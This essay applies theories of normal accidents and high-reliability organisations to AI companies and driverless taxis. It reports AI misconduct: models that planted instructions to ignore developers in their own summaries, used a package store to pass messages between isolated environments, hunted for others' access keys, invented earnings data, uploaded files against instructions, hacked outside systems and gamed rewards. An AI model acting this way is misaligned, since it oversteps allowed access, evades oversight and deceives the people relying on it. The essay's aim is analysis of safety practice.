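A few organisations have run dangerous technology for decades with far fewer accidents than expected, so high reliability is possible. The companies that build the most advanced AI have not yet shown that they can match it. In 2026 they disclosed embarrassing incidents and stopped valuable work to fix problems, but outsiders revealed some of the failures first. Waymo's driverless taxis have a much better record, though they work under conditions that most AI agents don't share.

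### Perrow's normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system until a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the command to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Their instruments also suggested the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

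The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no amount of care would prevent every accident of this kind. He blamed two properties of the plant. Its interactions were complex, meaning parts affected one another in ways that designers had not planned and operators could not easily see. Its parts were also tightly coupled, so one event led quickly to the next and left little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when things go wrong in surprising ways, as they often do, people usually have time to fix them. Failures spread fast in a dam because it is tightly coupled, but its interactions are simple enough for engineers to foresee most failures.

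A system with both properties needs people on the spot who can investigate and improvise when something unexpected happens, but it also needs central control and drilled responses because it is tightly coupled. Perrow thought an organisation could not provide both at once. Extra safeguards might not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but keeping chemical plants and air travel and trying to improve them.

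Perrow used "normal" to mean that such accidents are built into the system, even if they are rare. A plant that runs for 30 years without an accident therefore doesn't refute his theory, which makes the theory hard to test.

### Organisations that avoid accidents

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to manage what Perrow considered impossible. They watched people at work on American aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not.

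The carriers resolved Perrow's dilemma by following a strict hierarchy in routine work but, in an emergency, giving authority to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. In one well-known story, a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool. The next day, his superiors praised him in front of the crew for reporting his own mistake.

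Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld (1999) condensed the group's findings into five habits, which Dietterich later summarised for AI researchers.

| Habit | What people do |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Report every mistake, study near misses, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different expertise and hold frequent adversarial reviews |
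| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that constantly checks whether the system is behaving as it does for the reasons they think |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising responses to surprises |
| Under-specification of structures, which later writers call deference to expertise | Let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, and let the person who knows most decide |

The evidence that these habits cause safety is weaker than it looks, because the Berkeley group picked organisations that had succeeded and then described what they had in common. To show that the habits made the difference, researchers would also have to look for them in similar organisations that had disasters. An aircraft carrier also has advantages that few companies can copy, such as constant training and a technology that changes slowly.

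### Sagan's test of the two views

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion or war, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group. Sagan searched the archives to find out how close the military had come to either.

He found many close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

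Another case supports Perrow's suspicion of extra safeguards. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber circling there to watch over a radar station that would warn of a Soviet attack, so that if contact with the station was lost, commanders could tell an attack from a broken telephone line. If the bombs had gone off and destroyed the station, it would have looked very much like the start of a war.

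Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that the military learned less from these events than the Berkeley theory predicts, partly because units had reasons to hide them. But none of the close calls ended in catastrophe, and the officer on the runway did what a member of a high reliability organisation should do. The same event can therefore support either theory. Sagan's evidence is a strong reason not to trust a clean safety record, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe was inevitable.

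Leveson and three colleagues criticised both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can often remove a hazard or loosen the coupling instead of adding safeguards. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers keep aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. That also makes it a poor counterexample to Perrow, who was worried about systems without such slack. Leveson's group also objected to leaving decisions to front-line staff, because a choice that is sensible from one person's position can endanger the whole system.

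Their criticism is the most useful part of this debate for AI because it shifts the question from whether accidents are inevitable to which systems people choose to build.

### Drift and the normalization of deviance

An organisation that starts out careful may not stay careful. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing seven people, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time the shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage, judged it acceptable and carried on. People who had once regarded any damage as a warning came to expect it, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

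Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so enforcing them more strictly would not have helped much. Dissent was not enough either. Kroll and colleagues recount that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the rockets' intended temperature range, but pressure on NASA and its contractor outweighed their warnings.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen traced the drift to ordinary economics. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the point where accidents happen, and nobody can see exactly where that point is. Multiple safeguards can hide this movement, because when one fails and the others hold, there is no accident and people learn that they can do without the failed one.

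The refund assistant's supervisor could drift in this way. If the model rarely makes a mistake, approving requests without reading them causes no visible problems. The shop may then see that the supervisor handles 300 requests a day with no complaints, and raise the number to 400.

### AI on Perrow's two scales

The most capable AI systems are complex in Perrow's sense. Nobody can work out in advance how a model will respond to an unusual request, and agents find connections that their designers did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe models in training environments that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The models exchanged requests and answers by using an internal store for software packages as a message board.

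Coupling varies much more. Physics determines how fast a reactor heats up, but a developer can usually choose how soon an agent's actions take effect. The table below pairs an example of the kind Perrow used with an AI system that seems comparable.

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | A post office; a model that sorts scanned letters by address | A dam; a model that controls one machine behind a hardware interlock |
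| Complex interactions | A university; an assistant that drafts reports for a person to check | A nuclear power station; agents that change live systems for many customers at once |

An operator can often add slack to a system. The shop could hold every refund for 24 hours before the money leaves its account, which gives staff a day to notice something odd. This costs very little, whereas nuclear engineers cannot delay the processes in a reactor in the same way. Perrow's pessimism is therefore less convincing for many uses of AI than it was for nuclear power.

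Commercial pressure works against reliability, because customers buy agents to get things done quickly and without asking. A shared model also links otherwise unrelated businesses. If 10,000 shops rent the same model, a bad update can reach all of them on the same afternoon, and each shop's own precautions do nothing to slow its spread.

### Reliability as a condition for using AI

Dietterich sides with the Berkeley group. He argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI together have to work as a high reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it can't achieve this. He also wants AI systems to monitor the people for overconfidence and inattention, and to have the power to halt operations. This would add a complex safeguard of the kind Perrow warned about.

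His main condition is sensible but hard to apply. Roberts defines a highly reliable organisation as one that has avoided catastrophe over a long period, and a hospital with a new AI system has no such record. A workable version would let the hospital start with uses where mistakes do little damage and take on more dangerous ones as its record grows. For a small shop, it makes more sense to limit what the assistant can do than to expect staff to be as disciplined as a warship's crew.

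Kroll and colleagues list six lessons from earlier disasters and argue that AI companies have not learned them.

| Lesson | Earlier failure | Sign of it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | *Challenger* | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers have no veto over a release |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which later sank | Companies talk of a race, and test versions become infrastructure |
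| Bad news does not travel | Silicon Valley Bank | Research on harms has to pass through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Companies leave safety to filters and prompts |
| Blame moves down to operators | Uber's crash at Tempe, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver | A human reviewer answers for the tool's mistakes |

The bank is the least familiar case and perhaps the most instructive. Its risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, interest rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

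The Berkeley studies looked only at organisations that avoided accidents, and this list has the opposite weakness because it draws only on organisations that had them. Plenty of companies rush and dislike bad news without ever having a disaster, and nobody has counted them, so the list is better evidence of what to look for than of how likely an accident is.

Kroll and colleagues also warn against trying to install a safety culture as if it were software. In experiments, for example, appointing a devil's advocate has limited effect if others know the person is only playing a part. Kroll and colleagues argue that an objection matters most if managers have agreed in advance to treat it as decisive.

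Large internet companies already do this for outages, with what they call an error budget. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it may be down for

> 0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 ≈ 43 minutes

in a 30-day month. Once it has used up the 43 minutes, its engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Managers can overrule them, but only at some cost to themselves. The shop could have a similar rule that nobody may give the assistant a new tool in a month when its limit check has blocked more than five improper payments. The method suits frequent, small failures. It makes no sense to budget for one catastrophe a year.

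### Reports of failure by AI developers

An organisation preoccupied with failure should promptly report incidents, including those that did no harm. OpenAI published six incident reports on 16 September 2026. According to Fried and Sabin, one model had put instructions to ignore its developers in its own summaries of earlier work, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another searched public code for other people's access keys, failed to get the data it needed, and then invented a company's earnings. In other cases, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, or despite instructions to use only local files.

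Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The company promises to publish it within six business days if it is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those that involve other organisations, take longer.

These deadlines help only after somebody has noticed a problem. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, while *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says OpenAI observed all six in the previous six months. If both are right, more than four months passed before OpenAI noticed the earliest one.

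In several cases, outsiders raised an incident before the AI company publicly acknowledged its AI's role. *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) records that Hugging Face announced an intrusion a week before OpenAI said that its own AI was responsible. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June. The public learned of it on 24 September from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

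OpenAI was also slow to discuss an attack by a swarm of its agents on a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed the attack only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that does not fully address the allegation about executives.

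OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm. The wiki attack may not fit either category well, so OpenAI's argument has some merit, but an aircraft carrier's crew would report a lost tool without needing a category for it.

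### Outside scrutiny

Outside reviewers can offer a second opinion that a company's own staff may be unwilling or unable to give. In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic let the review appear without redactions.

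METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automating AI research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models in use in July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

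Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind such verdicts. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is real, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason.

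Both leading companies have since given independent evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

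Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also cites METR's admission that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to turn down an audit. METR's published criticism suggests that it has kept some independence, but it can't make Anthropic act on its findings.

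Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors normally compare a company's records with an agreed standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control. Evaluators then have to rely on their own judgement, and if the evidence is secret, nobody else can learn from it or correct any mistakes.

The American government's timetable has the same problem. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before the standards are set. The commitments are also voluntary, although Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, had called for mandatory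 independent audits in a September letter to OpenAI.

### Staff who object

Anyone on an aircraft carrier can stop the planes, whereas an OpenAI employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident, and whose colleagues disagree, may take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that OpenAI promises in the policy to send a first reply within two business days. OpenAI also checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after it closes a case.

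These rules make it easier to speak up, but the people who want to release the product still make the decision. They sometimes listen, as when OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. It is a good sign that staff argue about this, but it is worrying that the public learned of it through a news site. Neither company has said how much internal opposition would stop a release.

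Anthropic has become less willing to bind itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses critics' complaint that the company's current safety policy abandons earlier promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility. He also lists safety measures that cost the company money, such as strict filters on biological questions. Accepting those costs is evidence of concern about safety. But flexibility also lets managers set aside inconvenient objections, which is why Kroll and colleagues put so much weight on commitments made beforehand.

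### Daily operations and recovery

Sensitivity to operations is the habit that AI developers show least. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic took 11 months to notice a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself.

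Anthropic's own account of training in early 2026 gives a clear example of the drift Rasmussen described. Models learn from large numbers of practice tasks, and a badly made task can reward them for cheating. By the spring, the company was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. Automatic monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but people had to decide each case, and they sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

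The company then slowed product development to fix problems, which organisations under commercial pressure find difficult. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. In February it had already discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. These steps are good evidence that the company is committed to resilience, at least in recovering from problems. There is less public evidence that AI companies rehearse for surprises.

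Anthropic's reluctance to simplify is inconsistent. It revised its explanation of its test incidents as evidence came in, but it also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". According to critics cited by Mowshowitz, Anthropic later walked back the letter.

### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis provide a longer record of AI in public use. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran them in San Francisco until a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of one on 2 October 2023. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

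The software fault was serious but repairable, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to fix it. The way Cruise reported the accident did more damage. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. At those meetings, staff played a video of the accident but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept the officials from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. In 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and that December General Motors stopped funding its taxis.

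Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has done far better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that, compared with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. Waymo employees wrote the study, and the 85% figure depends on only a handful of crashes. But Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show a similar advantage.

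Those miles include many versions of the software, and the average conceals faults that Waymo had to repair.

| Recall | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a towed pickup truck |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a telephone pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |

The first recall shows that cars running the same software can make the same mistake. Two Waymos hit the same badly towed truck within minutes of each other. The last recall shows that a repair can fail. Waymo had updated its cars by mid-November 2025, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after that.

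The overall crash rate would not reveal quickly that a new version was worse. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash every 4 million miles and Waymo has one every 40 million. An update doubles Waymo's rate to one in 20 million, and the new version drives 8 million miles before the next update. The expected number of serious crashes is 8/20, or 0.4, so the chance that there are none is

> e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67

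The worse version would have a perfect record two times out of three, so Waymo has to learn from much more common events, such as hard braking and minor scrapes. The Berkeley group would recognise this as studying near misses.

Waymo has several advantages over the developer of a general-purpose agent. Its cars do one job in areas the company has mapped. A crash is hard to overlook, and since 2021 US rules have required companies to report driverless car crashes. A car that can't handle a situation can usually slow down and stop, and an error in one car rarely spreads to others.

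That last advantage disappeared for an evening on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote employees to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and cars stood blocking the streets. This cautious rule had worked well when only a few cars needed help at the same time.
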